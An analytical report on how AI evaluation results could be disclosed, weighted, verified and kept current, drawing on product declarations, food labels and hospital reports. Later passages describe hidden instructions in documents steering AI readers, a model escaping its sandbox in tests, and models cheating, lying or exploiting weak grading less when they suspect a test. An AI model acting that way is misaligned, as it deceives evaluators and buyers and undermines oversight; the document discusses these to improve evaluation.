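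Gordienko and colleagues suggest a method that gives an answer more often. The scorer takes a majority vote of the indicators on each pair of models. If the votes produce a consistent ranking, the scorer reports it. If they don't, the scorer reports the model that beats all the others. If there is no such model, the scorer reports the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. In the example with X, Y and Z, this shortlist contains all three, so it doesn't help. The method was also tested on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine learning results. The votes gave a consistent ranking on 40 datasets, a single winner on another 21, and a shortlist that left out at least one model on 18 of the remaining 19.

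The method gives each indicator one vote, which weights them equally even though the method appears to need no weights. If a committee lists three similar coding tests and one prompt injection test, coding gets three of the four votes. Margins of victory don't count, so a model could narrowly win two tests, badly lose a third, and still win overall. Giving indicators equal votes and ignoring margins are both value choices, though less visible than published weights.

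### Letting the reader choose

Another solution is to publish the figures with a calculator and let readers enter their own weights. Dynaboard, which researchers at Facebook launched in 2021, let visitors change how much accuracy, speed, memory use, robustness and fairness counted, and reordered the models accordingly. BenchHub lets users choose a mixture of questions instead. For a legal chatbot, its developers selected English questions that tested legal knowledge and reasoning. The model that had come second on a general mixture moved into first place, and one of the top five dropped out. The developers tried five uses, and the models in the top five changed each time, but the winner sometimes stayed the same, as it did for a guide to traditional Korean art.

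Letting readers choose their own weights answers ISO's objection better than a single official weighting, because the weights then reflect the values of the person making the choice. Those weights can also be based partly on facts. Suppose a hospital receives 100,000 letters a year. Each hidden instruction that a model follows costs the hospital $20,000, and each letter put in the wrong pile costs $5. The first model follows 2% of hidden instructions and misplaces 1% of letters, while the second follows 5% and misplaces 0.6%.

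The second model saves the hospital $2,000 a year on misplaced letters. But each letter with a hidden instruction costs an average of $400 with the first model and $1,000 with the second, so the first model is cheaper if the hospital receives at least four such letters a year. The hospital's security staff can try to estimate that number, but the organisation that publishes a general score can't do so for every buyer. Putting a price on a leaked medical history is still a value choice, though the hospital is better placed to make it than an AI developer.

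Many readers won't have such estimates, so they will have no basis for choosing the percentages to enter in a calculator. They may find it easier to agree on a range. Suppose the hospital's managers can't settle on a weight for test 1 in the first example but agree that it should be between 45% and 60%, with the rest split equally between the other two tests. A scores higher throughout this range, with 71.75 against 70.83 at 45% and 74 against 70.6 at 60%, so they don't need to agree on an exact number. If their range were 30% to 50%, it would include the turning point of 39%, and they could only conclude that the choice depends on the weight.

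A publisher could also report the result for every possible set of weights. If all divisions of 100% among the three tests count equally, B wins in 53% of cases and A in 47%. This would show that the one-point lead under equal weights means very little. But treating all weightings as equally plausible is itself a judgement, since almost nobody would defend some of them, such as giving organic chemistry 98%.

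Even a narrow range of weights can leave a long ranking unsettled. Zhang and Hardt replaced some of the correct answers in a benchmark's tests with random ones. This brings the models' scores on a test closer together without changing their expected order, so it has the same effect as reducing the test's weight. They then searched for the combination of weights that changed the overall ranking most. Among 100 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averaged six tests, they could reverse the order of 13% of pairs and move one model by about 45 places, with no test counting more than twice as much as another. This is close to a worst case, and benchmarks whose tests agreed more with each other were generally more stable. Still, few people could say with confidence that one of six tests deserves less than twice the weight of another.

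Letting readers choose the weights works least well when a model could harm people other than those readers. Almost every buyer could sensibly give zero weight to a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons. An official weighting could give that test 30%, but good results on other tests could still offset a bad result on it. A required minimum score would prevent this. If test 3 in the first example measured how reliably the models refused such help, and a regulator required a score of 60, B would fail with its 58 whatever the weights.

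## What readers do with figures and with grades

A buyer can apply her own weights only to figures she reads and understands. Supporters of an overall score doubt that many buyers will do either. Food labels are a good test case because some give a grade, others give figures, and researchers have tried both on the same products.

Some of these experiments test whether people can tell which product is healthier, and others test whether people then buy it. A label may help people identify the healthier product and still have little effect on what they buy.

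### Understanding food labels

Egnell, Talati and colleagues (2018), in *Objective Understanding of Front-of-Package Nutrition Labels*, tested five labels on 12,015 people in 12 countries. In an online survey, each participant ranked three pizzas, three cakes and three breakfast cereals by nutritional quality, first without labels and then with one of the five labels on the same products. The table shows how much the number of correct rankings rose with each label. The last column compares each label's odds of a bigger improvement with those of the label that shows only numbers.

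| Label | What it shows | Pizzas | Cakes | Cereals | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nutri-Score | One coloured grade from A to E | +47% | +229% | +95% | 3.07 |
| Multiple Traffic Lights | The amount of each nutrient, in red, amber or green | +30% | +143% | +50% | 1.77 |
| Health Star Rating | One overall rating in stars | +19% | +87% | +46% | 1.37 |
| Warning symbol | A warning for each nutrient above a limit | +13% | +92% | +40% | 1.28 |
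| Reference Intakes | Grams and percentages per portion | +12% | +17% | +27% | 1 |

Every label helped, and Nutri-Score came first in all 12 countries. The numbers-only label, which most resembles an EPD, came last overall.

Colour may explain part of this. The traffic lights, which give no overall verdict, did better than the single-colour stars, which do give one. The warning symbol, which works like a set of limits, did worse because fewer than half of the people who had it on their packages remembered seeing it. Among participants who remembered their label, it rose to second place.

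The task also suited a grade, because participants had to rank the products by overall quality, which is what Nutri-Score shows. Someone with high blood pressure who wants the pizza with the least salt would learn more from the figures. Two of the researchers, Serge Hercberg and Chantal Julia, had helped to develop Nutri-Score.

People don't necessarily notice that they understand a grade better than figures. In *A 20-Country Comparative Assessment of the Effectiveness of Nutri-Score vs. NutrInform Battery* (He, Mazzù and Baccelloni, 2023), 4,560 people in the European Union each rated one of two labels. The NutrInform Battery, which Italian ministries helped to develop, shows the calories, fats, sugar and salt in a serving, with battery symbols for the share of a day's intake. It got higher average ratings than Nutri-Score for being easy to understand (5.10 against 4.48) and for helping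 with shopping (5.01 against 4.09). But participants didn't have to show that they had understood the label they rated.

The batteries differ from the plain numbers in the 12-country study, so the two results don't contradict each other. But they suggest that asking people which format they prefer is a poor way to find out which one works. Hibbard, Slovic and Jewett describe the same problem with medical information in *Informing Consumer Decisions in Health Care*. People can use only a few variables in a decision but often ask for more. The praise Evaluation Cards received in interviews is therefore little evidence of how well its users would choose a model.

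### What shoppers bought

In 2016 the French health authorities wanted to know which of four nutrition labels to endorse. *Effects of front-of-pack labels on the nutritional quality of supermarket food purchases* (Dubois, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial of the labels in 60 supermarkets, with ten randomly assigned to each label and 20 to none. Assistants put 1.9 million stickers on 1,266 products, including pizzas, croissants, sliced bread and canned ravioli. The researchers then used loyalty-card data on about 1.7 million purchases to compare each shopper's habits with those in the same weeks of the previous year.

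The packages already had a table of nutrition figures on the back, so the trial showed what a label adds when buyers have the figures. Anyone designing a disclosure scheme for AI faces a similar choice about whether to add a label to the figures.

Before and during the trial, interviewers also asked shoppers to rank three products by nutritional quality, using the table on the back or, once the labels were in place, the label on the front.

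| Label | What it shows | Correct rankings before the labels | Correct rankings with the labels | Change in purchases of the healthiest third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nutri-Score | One coloured grade from A to E | 56% | 89% | +14% |
| SENS | One of four coloured symbols, with advice on how often to eat the food | 65% | 79% | +4% |
| Nutri-Couleurs | Figures for each nutrient, with traffic-light colours | 61% | 28% | +8% |
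| Nutri-Repère | Figures for each nutrient, with blue bars | 61% | 21% | +6% |
| No label | Only the table on the back | 55% | 52% | |

Only Nutri-Score's effect on purchases was statistically significant at the 5% level. The increases for SENS and Nutri-Repère are calculated from the trial's estimates. Even Nutri-Score did not stop people from buying the least healthy products. With Nutri-Score, the average quality of the labelled food in a shopper's basket rose by 2.5%, or 0.02 standard deviations, a tiny change that could be due to chance.

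The same labels had, on average, 17 times as much effect in an earlier laboratory experiment by Crosetto and colleagues as in the supermarkets. Participants in the experiment shopped from a catalogue, first without labels and then with them, and had to buy some of what they chose. Dubois and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. The laboratory participants knew that researchers were watching them, had seen the unlabelled catalogue minutes earlier, and found a label on every product. Other researchers had meanwhile used the laboratory results to estimate that Nutri-Score could prevent about 7,680 deaths in France. People could easily make similar forecasts about an AI disclosure scheme.

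The trial is stronger evidence for Nutri-Score than for grades in general. SENS also gives a single overall rating, but it had almost no effect on purchases. Dubois and colleagues compared the two summary labels with the two that give figures and found no significant difference in what people bought.

The results for understanding look much more dramatic, with correct rankings falling from 61% to 21% for one of the figures labels. Guessing would get 17% right. But the researchers took the correct ranking from the formula behind Nutri-Score, which counts fibre and protein, which the figures labels don't show, and measures nutrients per 100 grams instead of per portion. A shopper could therefore read Nutri-Repère perfectly and still give an answer that was marked wrong. Nutri-Couleurs came second for healthy purchases, even though shoppers who used it did badly in the ranking task.

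An experiment with AI results could easily go wrong in the same way. If it counts the model with the best overall score as the right answer, participants who see that score will do best. A fair test would ask participants beforehand what they need the model to do, and then check whether the model they choose can do it.

Manufacturers were free to leave the labels off their products, and the trial found no significant effect on sales of unlabelled food. The French shoppers apparently drew no conclusions from a missing label, whereas the EvalEval Coalition expects readers to draw them from a blank cell. If buyers of AI models behave like the shoppers, a developer could leave out a bad result with little consequence, unless the rules made the field compulsory.

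### Choosing a hospital

Reports on hospital quality resemble AI evaluations more closely than food labels do, because they contain many technical indicators and a bad choice can do serious harm. *Less Is More in Presenting Quality Information to Consumers* (Peters, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2007) reports three experiments in which people chose between hospitals. A conference presentation of the work (Peters, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2006) described the participants as a convenience sample of 303 working-age adults. The experiments found that simpler presentations helped people understand the information and choose better, and helped most those who were less good with numbers.

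Simplifying information can mean summarising it or improving its layout. Healthcare Innovation's *Considering the Confused Healthcare Consumer* includes an interview about a health insurance experiment. Participants were 14% more likely to pick a high-value plan when they saw a cost summary instead of five cost figures. Moving the quality information from above the costs to beside them raised that likelihood by 15%. Rearranging the page helped as much as summarising it, and would require no decision about how much weight to give each figure.

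Cutting the number of indicators doesn't always help. Zwijnenberg, Hendriks and colleagues (2012), in *Understanding and using comparative healthcare information*, gave 414 Dutch adults information on three hospitals that perform hip and knee surgery. Each participant saw 3, 7, 11 or 15 quality indicators. The number of indicators slightly affected how well they understood the information but didn't affect which hospital they chose. Their age and reading skills mattered more.

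This experiment was probably too easy to settle the question for AI. The researchers had designed one hospital to be at least as good as the others on every indicator, so participants could pick it without weighing one indicator against another. Buyers comparing frontier models will rarely have such an option. They may have to choose between a model that resists hidden instructions better and one that misplaces fewer letters, and extra indicators might well cause more difficulty in that choice than they did in the experiment.

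*Information Presentation Features and Comprehensibility of Hospital Report Cards* looked at how ten German hospital websites presented death rates for a heart procedure. Its results suggest ways to help readers without combining indicators. People picked the hospital with the lowest rate more often when the site ranked hospitals by performance, used traffic-light symbols or explained whether a high number was good or bad. Showing a range for good quality also helped.

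An AI declaration could adopt some of these features and stay close to an EPD. Writing "lower is better" next to a failure rate explains the scale without judging the model. Giving a range for good quality requires a judgment, because someone has to decide where "good" begins. A ranking would break the EPD rule against comparisons, though a website that collects declarations could let visitors sort them by one indicator.

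Even well-designed reports may not reach their intended readers. *Perspective of potential patients on the hospital volume-outcome relationship* cites a review by the medical evidence network Cochrane, which found that publishing quality data may make little or no difference to which providers people use in the long run. German hospitals have had to publish quality reports since 2005, but few people know about them, probably partly because patients trust their doctors to send them to a suitable hospital. Buyers of AI models may similarly rely on a consultant or a professional association, in which case the declaration mainly needs to suit the adviser.

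### People who read EPDs for a living

The main readers of EPDs are professionals, who should find figures easier to use than shoppers or patients do. In *Making use of Life Cycle Assessment and Environmental Product Declarations*, Galindro, Welling and colleagues (2020) surveyed 55 professionals in 21 countries, including managers, researchers and consultants. About 73% of those who used EPDs did so at least once a week.

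Only 56% of respondents used EPDs to compare products, although ISO names comparison as one of their purposes, while 73% made comparisons with other life cycle assessments. Of those who made comparisons, about two thirds thought they could identify the product with less impact, but they had no common method, and nobody mentioned following a rule. Some studied the underlying report in detail. Others compared the product with an average or a similar product, or looked at a few indicators such as energy and water use.

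The respondents trusted EPDs more than comparisons between them. About 70% gave EPDs one of the two highest ratings for credibility, while 78% gave self-declared claims one of the two lowest. This is a point in favour of a verified declaration for AI, since a system card is closest to a self-declared claim. Of the answers about the weaknesses of EPDs, however, 41% concerned comparability and only 17% concerned the difficulty of understanding the results, so these readers wanted better common rules more than simpler documents.

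Many EPDs may also serve a purpose that doesn't require close reading. In Galindro and colleagues' survey, the most common reason for using EPDs was to meet customers' requirements, followed by environmental management systems and marketing. A supplier can satisfy a customer who asks for an EPD by sending one, and a builder complying with California's limits needs only the climate figure. The paper doesn't report how many indicators respondents usually read or how often they read only the climate figure, so we can't tell from the survey whether professionals use the whole EPD.

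Only 14 people answered a second questionnaire, which asked how to present the results. They considered simple formats, such as a single score, more suitable than detailed tables for comparisons. They split evenly on whether a fair benchmark was possible for products in the same category. The researchers conclude that non-specialists should get simpler formats, but this goes beyond the answers, because no format won majority support for communicating with those readers.

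The survey probably overstates how well the average professional copes with EPDs. The team recruited through the International EPD System's network, LinkedIn groups and personal contacts, which reached about 8,000 people. The 55 who responded are probably unusually interested in the subject. If they have no agreed method for comparing two declarations, an architect who opens a declaration twice a year is unlikely to have a method either.

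### Labels for AI models

An experiment with AI models found a much larger effect on choice than the supermarket trial. Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, asked 365 adults in Britain to choose between two fictional models, one with five stars for performance and the other with three. Some participants also saw an energy grade, which was F for the five-star model and B for the three-star one.

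Without the energy grades, 4.7% of people chose the three-star model, compared with 39.3% when the grades were shown. The effect was stronger among people who cared more about the environment.

Participants then used the model they had chosen, though both options ran OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Those who had chosen the three-star option were less satisfied, with a median rating of 5.33 against 6.00, and thought the quality was lower. Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, in which people experience the lower quality they expect. They also checked whether people who had made the greener choice would then feel free to use the model more. They found no significant difference in the number or length of prompts, but the test was too weak to rule one out.

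The evidence for the placebo effect is weaker than the evidence on choice. The researchers randomly chose who saw the energy grades, but participants then picked their own model. People who pick a three-star model for the sake of the environment may rate things differently from the others. The stars may also have lowered their expectations more than the energy grade did. To separate these explanations, the researchers could assign the models and the labels at random.

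If the placebo effect is real, it would also make a grading scheme harder to check. Suppose a hospital introduces a model graded Fair and its staff complain about the answers. The grader might take the complaints as proof that the grade was right, although the grade may have caused some of them.

The experiment doesn't show that grades work better than figures, because no participant saw the energy use in watt-hours. It also involved only one low-stakes task, in a setting where the grade was hard to miss. The French trial is a reason to expect a smaller effect when people are busy with real work, though how much smaller is unknown.

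Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, interviewed 16 people, most of whom worked with AI, about a label modelled on the European energy label. The label combined accuracy, robustness, speed and energy use into an overall grade and also showed each separately. The interviewees made more than 50 remarks about how the label could help with decisions. One praised it for looking like something on a washing machine in a shop.

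They also found it confusing. In 20 remarks, they questioned how the overall grade was calculated, for instance how much accuracy counted compared with energy use. Several misunderstood the individual results too. One thought "robustness" meant that the model would rarely make things up, when it referred to how well the model coped with altered images. Readers who want to know why a model got a B still need an explanation of the figures behind the grade.

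Some interviewees wanted to set the weights themselves. One engineer explained that if he knew what his boss wanted, he could enter the weights and produce the matching label. This could help a firm apply its own priorities, but it could also help the engineer justify a model his boss had already picked.

The interviews give some evidence of how people use longer reports on models. Fischer and colleagues showed participants a research paper, a model card, a blog article and several other documents on the same type of image-recognition model. Many participants said they mostly relied on journalism and similar general sources, though some also needed papers for the details. The head of an AI start-up thought people who knew the label would no longer have to read the other documents. He also said he would rather test a model himself than rely on a label.

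By testing models on its own work, a hospital would learn a good deal that it couldn't learn from any declaration. If it tried three models on 500 old letters, it could see which one sorted them best. But those letters might not contain any hidden instructions, so the hospital would still need someone else's figures on prompt injection.

These interviews can't show how widespread the opinions are. The participants were volunteers, five had worked with at least one of the researchers, and Fischer had helped propose this kind of label. A model card for a small image-recognition model is also much easier to read than a 200-page system card.

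*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested how ten frontier models affect their users' wellbeing, with 809 measures and 48,540 simulated conversations. It argues that parents, teachers, doctors and policymakers are unlikely to consult leaderboards or technical papers before adopting a model, and proposes "AI nutrition labels" that summarise the results and link to the details. The claim about these readers seems plausible, but the paper offers it as a reason for its design, not as a finding. The food trials also suggest that the details of such a label will matter, since two labels that each gave a single verdict had very different results in French supermarkets.

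### Do shoppers tell us anything about firms and regulators?

The effect sizes in the food trials are of little use for predicting what large organisations would do. Part of the gap between laboratory and supermarket results probably comes from differences in attention, since a shopper may spend a few seconds choosing a pizza. A large organisation such as a hospital can spend weeks on a contract, hire an adviser and ask the developer for missing data.

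The finding that simple formats are easier to understand is more likely to apply to AI evaluations. Zwijnenberg and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can use about four to six aspects when choosing. A purchasing officer may be able to use a few more with practice, but not 212 benchmarks. The policymakers who tried Evaluation Cards also asked for clear takeaways, even though they work on technical subjects.

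Many business customers are also more like shoppers than like a large hospital. In a dental practice, the receptionist might choose a model from an on-screen menu, much as the participants in the British experiment did. A grade could influence that choice, but the receptionist would probably never open a declaration.

Regulators are the hardest group to learn about from these studies, because they have to decide whether a model is acceptable and no participant faced that question. A regulator can also demand the raw data, so it depends much less on the public format than a buyer does.

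A grade that hardly changes what people buy might still lead a company to improve its product. Dubois and colleagues did not measure whether manufacturers changed their recipes, as manufacturers have done in response to other labels. In 2025 some AI companies published new information after seeing their provisional scores in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, though publishing more information is easier than making a model safer.

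None of these experiments directly tests the central claim that people who buy AI models for an organisation choose better with an overall score than with separate figures. They also don't show whether such buyers would look at the figures if a grade appeared next to them, or whether buyers without a grade rely on a single headline result instead.

Researchers could test this directly by giving purchasing officers the same results for several models as a declaration, as a grade or as both, and checking how often each group picked the model that best fitted its stated needs. If 60% chose well with the declaration and 75% with the grade, a study would need about 150 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Finding 450 purchasing officers for the three groups would be difficult, since the EPD survey got 55 answers from a network of about 8,000.

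### Letting software read the declaration

The case for a grade depends largely on how little people can read, but a program can go through 3,600 entries in seconds, and software already loads EPD figures into models of buildings. Of the 14 professionals who answered the second EPD questionnaire, half thought that digital data had high potential to make such information more useful, and 64% thought the same of international harmonisation. Digital data needs harmonised rules, because a program that compares figures calculated under different rules will reach wrong answers.

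Besides loading the figures, an AI agent could compare three models for the purchasing officer. It could reject any model that fails the hospital's limits, drop any that another beats on every indicator, and list the results that come from different harnesses. It could then ask her how many letters with hidden instructions the hospital receives each year and calculate which of the remaining models would cost the least. She would get a short answer that reflects the hospital's needs without anyone publishing an official grade.

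This would work only if the declarations were complete. Most public AI results omit at least one basic setting, and an agent can't recover what nobody published. It might guess instead, so it should be required to report any missing information that could change the answer.

If the officer only asks which model is best, the agent has to choose how much weight to give each result, and its recommendation amounts to an overall score with unpublished weights. The hospital could prevent this by entering its own weights and limits and having ordinary software do the arithmetic.

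The agent would also probably run on a model from one of the companies under comparison, and it might favour that company's products even if no one intended it. A dishonest developer could hide instructions in its declaration that tell any AI reader to recommend its model, the same attack the hospital fears in its letters. A format that allows only numbers and fixed options in most fields would leave less room for such instructions.

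Some buyers may leave the choice of model to software. Klesel and Messer suggest that designers could have software send each request to the smallest model that can handle it. Someone would still have to set the rule for "can handle it", but they would do so once for thousands of requests and could justify the time to study the figures properly.

A hospital could test its agent before relying on it. It could write declarations for two invented models, choose the weights, and work out by hand which model should win. It could then ask the agent for a recommendation, swap the developers' names, and ask again. If the agent still recommends the same developer, it is using something other than the figures.

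## Can the figures be checked, and do they stay true?

A program that compares three declarations correctly can still recommend the wrong model if their figures are false or out of date. EPD programmes require verification and limit how long a declaration is valid, but both safeguards are harder to apply to an AI model than to a window.

### What the verifier of an EPD checks

Checking begins before any manufacturer calculates a result. Under the 2006 edition of ISO 14025, which BBSQ reprinted, at least three outsiders review the category rules. They must confirm, among other things, that the data the rules require will describe a product's significant environmental aspects.

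Once a manufacturer has drafted an EPD, a verifier examines the underlying data for accuracy and plausibility, then checks that the EPD matches them and follows the rules. If the data are inadequate, the programme operator may not publish the EPD.

Both editions of ISO 14025 allow an employee of the manufacturer to verify an EPD unless it is aimed at consumers. The 2006 edition requires that the employee took no part in the life cycle assessment or the declaration and has no conflict of interest arising from their position. If an AI programme copied this rule, one team at Anthropic could test Claude and another could verify the results. The declaration would have to state that the verification was internal, but many readers would probably notice only that it had been verified.

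The International EPD System goes further than ISO by requiring outside verification. A verifier may not also advise the manufacturer on the same EPD, and must report any pressure from the manufacturer to the programme. Verifiers read the full report on the life cycle assessment, check the calculations and can trace a sample of the numbers back to their sources. They can do this without visiting the factory, and they don't repeat the manufacturer's measurements. The programme recommends "reasonable" assurance, which means high confidence but not certainty. Albomay's inconsistent packaging weights passed outside verification.

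A company with many products can ask a certification body to approve its whole process instead. Its own staff then verify each EPD, while the certification body audits the process every year and checks at least one EPD per product category. The programme counts all of these EPDs as verified by a third party, although outsiders may never have looked at most of them.

Software can also reduce the work of verification. According to EPD International, the 2026 edition's new requirements for EPD tools include independent verification of the tools. The International EPD System already had such a scheme. Whoever verifies an EPD made with an approved tool can skip the parts that the tool's verifier has covered. If the tool also protects all its input and output data, a yearly check can replace the checks of individual EPDs.

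The AI counterpart would be a verified harness. A competent check of SecEval's software could have caught the five-token limit that gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%, and every model tested afterwards would have benefited from the fix. Whoever verifies a particular result would still need to confirm which model the developer had connected to the harness.

### Who could verify AI results?

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, reject the internal verification that ISO allows. They think a company's own auditors, even if independent of the product teams, are too close to the company to provide credible assurance by themselves. They want outsiders, such as non-profits, security firms or accountants, to examine AI developers at one of four levels of assurance.

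| Level | Duration | Main access | What the auditor could catch | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internal workings, samples of test logs, safety documents, interviews with staff | Careless testing, selective reporting of favourable results | $1 million or more |
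| 3, high | Several years | Everything about all models, including training data and major decisions | Most concealment, large training runs that the company hasn't disclosed | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate, well-funded deception | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates very uncertain. In January 2026 they thought only level 1 was achievable immediately, and that level 2 could follow by the middle of the year. They recommend level 1 for all frontier AI, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Some of them work for organisations, including METR, that assess AI developers, so they have an interest in more audits. Still, readers would learn much more from a scale like this than from the word "verified".

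METR's review of Mythos 5.1 comes closest to level 1. METR could see the model's reasoning as well as its answers, but it had access for ten business days, half the minimum that the EU's code of practice considers appropriate for most evaluations. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had even less time, about a week. Testers who have three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones, so if they find nothing, that is weak evidence that there is nothing to find.

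Charnock and colleagues also distinguish three depths of access. With black-box access, a tester can only send the model requests and read its responses. Grey-box access also reveals some of the internal workings, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next token, and lets the tester train the model further on data they choose. White-box access gives full access to the internal workings. Deeper access matters because a model may have dangerous knowledge that its training has taught it to withhold, and further training can bring that knowledge out. But deeper access also carries risks for the developer, such as a tester using the probabilities to work out the model's size, which the developer may want to keep secret.

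How much access a verifier needs depends on what the declaration claims. A verifier needs only black-box access, the scenarios and the harness to check that Mythos 5.2 left its sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios. Checking a claim that the model could not help someone make a weapon would require more access, because the verifier would want to try everything an attacker might try. An EPD contains results without conclusions, so a declaration modelled on it would be among the easier AI documents to verify.

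A verifier of AI results can also repeat the tests, whereas Albomay's verifier cannot rerun a year of production at a foundry. Brundage and colleagues include this at level 2, where auditors repeat a sample of the developer's tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers get.

Suppose a developer publishes results on 212 benchmarks, the same number Anthropic gave METR, and ten of them are wrong. A verifier who reran 20 benchmarks chosen at random would have a 64% chance of including at least one of the ten, and 40 reruns would raise that to 88%. If only one result were wrong, 20 reruns would have a 9% chance of including it. The verifier should therefore also rerun the benchmarks whose results matter most, as the International EPD System advises its verifiers to check the processes that most influence a product's impact.

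The choice of verifier matters as much as the method. Manufacturers normally find and hire their own EPD verifiers, and Brundage and colleagues warn that this arrangement has caused repeated problems in other industries. METR avoids part of the problem by working for Anthropic unpaid, but it still depends on the company for access to the next model. A programme operator could reduce this dependence by collecting the fees and assigning the verifiers itself. The International EPD System already reserves the right to assign verifiers.

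A government tester such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) doesn't need the developers' money, but relying on one institution has its own risks. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests after AI agents in one of them acted against real people. It couldn't resume most of its testing until around the start of October. AISI also doesn't intend to impose rules on developers. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it offers to help them establish practices that could later inform technical standards.

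### Results that only the verifier may see

An EPD usually gives totals for a product's life cycle or for whole stages of it, which protects details of the manufacturing process. Those details stay in the confidential project report on the life cycle assessment. In the International EPD System, a manufacturer may also replace a secret ingredient with a generic description, as long as it follows the rules on declaring hazardous substances.

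Anyone can ask for the verification report, which lists the verifier's comments and the replies from whoever carried out the assessment. A sceptical buyer can therefore find out what the verifier questioned without seeing the confidential data. An AI declaration could easily come with a similar report.

AI developers also have to protect dangerous details. Charnock and colleagues point out that full test transcripts could contain information about particular pathogens. A developer can safely publish that a model answered 44% of virology questions correctly, but publishing the answers might not be safe.

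Other industries have ways of showing such material to a few outsiders. Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire automatically, logs of every file a tester opens, and reading rooms on the developer's premises. The model can stay on the developer's servers while the tester works through a controlled interface. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors publish a summary or a redacted report and give the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators.

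In AI verification, the verifier's test questions must also be kept secret from the developer, which could otherwise train its model on them. This problem doesn't arise with Albomay's ingots. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer, might allow a test in which neither side sees the other's secrets. Anthropic and AISI have tried this with software from OpenMined, but so far only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

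A developer can still refuse to show the verifier something. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors then draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do, unless the company has a good reason for refusing. An EPD-style sheet has no place for conclusions, but it could have a field for what the verifier asked to see and didn't get.

### How long a declaration lasts

An EPD is normally valid for five years. During that time, EPD International's *Mandatory Annual Internal Follow-Up to Ensure EPD Compliance* requires the manufacturer to check at least once a year that the information still holds. The manufacturer must update the EPD and have it verified again if an indicator rises by 10%, if the EPD contains an error, or if there is a major change, such as a move to another factory. A manufacturer that doesn't correct the EPD within six months may lose it.

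An improvement of 10% doesn't require an update, because a buyer who relies on the old figure will get a better product than expected. This rule works less well for AI. If a model's score on a virology test rises, a medical researcher will be pleased but a regulator will be worried, so the rules would have to require updates for changes in either direction.

AI models also change much faster than windows. METR reviewed three versions of Mythos between June and November 2026. A developer can also change a model's behaviour without changing its version number, by adjusting the safety filters, adding a tool or rewriting the standing instructions. According to Brundage and colleagues, such changes can make a finding misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to specify the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model, and to lapse automatically when any of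 these changes materially.

Someone then has to define a material change, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on how. If every adjustment to a filter counted as material, no declaration would stay valid for long. Developers might even put off repairing a weak filter because the repair would invalidate their declaration. A committee could instead require a short retest after each change. If a model fails 3% of the time, a retest with 1,000 scenarios would detect a doubling to 6% about nine times out of ten. It would miss most small changes, but those matter less.

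A deeper check such as Level 2 takes months, so Anthropic could replace a model before the auditors finished with it. The process certification used for EPDs may fit better. An outside verifier could spend months examining how a company tests its models and reports the results, then spot-check the figures for each new version. Brundage and colleagues propose something similar, with occasional thorough reviews of how the company is run, extra reviews when it releases a model, and automated monitoring of whatever changes daily. As with windows, the weakness is that the company's own staff would verify most of the figures.

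Verifiers would also need access to old versions of a model. Charnock and colleagues want outside testers to keep access to a model after the developer replaces it, so they can repeat earlier results. Customers may still be using the old version too. EPD International's *What is the validity of an EPD?* sensibly lets an expired EPD stay online for people who still have the product, but doesn't let the manufacturer use it in marketing.

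### Tests that wear out

A figure can remain correct but become uninformative. In June 2026, METR (2026) gave Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some that every public model METR had tested before had failed, and METR concluded that it couldn't set an upper limit without harder tasks. A declaration of the share solved would have been accurate, but it would have given only a lower limit on the model's abilities, when a regulator needs to know the upper limit.

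Unlike a measurement in kilograms, a test score has a maximum. Evaluation rules could require the words "at least" next to any score close to that maximum, and set a date after which developers may no longer use the test for new declarations.

Tests also become less useful when their questions become public. Brundage and colleagues recommend that developers promise not to look at, keep or train on an auditor's questions without permission. Auditors could also plant distinctive text among the questions. If a later model can reproduce it, the developer has probably trained on the test. But secret questions make the result harder for everyone else to judge, because only the auditor could notice a bad one. An EPD's category rules are public, so a competitor can read them and object to a bad assumption.

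### Models that suspect a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on the institute's pre-release tests, that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. A related problem for declarations is that the declared failure rate will be too low if a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested. Mythos 5.2 often suspected this in Anthropic's audits, though a model that suspects a test may still behave exactly as it would in ordinary use.

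The error could be large. Suppose a model fails in 31 of 1,000 scenarios and suspects it is being tested in 900 of them. If it never fails when it suspects a test, all 31 failures fall among the other 100 scenarios, and its failure rate there is 31% instead of 3.1%. If suspicion makes no difference, 3.1% is right. The declaration would report 3.1% in both cases, and running more scenarios wouldn't help.

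peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, describes a small experiment on this. The researcher gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with or without an opening line saying that it was part of a benchmark. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

The same post shows how test recognition could distort a comparison. On a benchmark of such temptations, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 about 30%. But peralice had the impression from the models' work that they lied and exploited weak grading about equally often, and that Fable 5.2 mainly avoided traps it could recognise. Peralice spent only a couple of days on this and calls it very tentative. If that impression is right, a buyer comparing failure rates could choose the model that is best at spotting tests, believing it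 to be much more honest.

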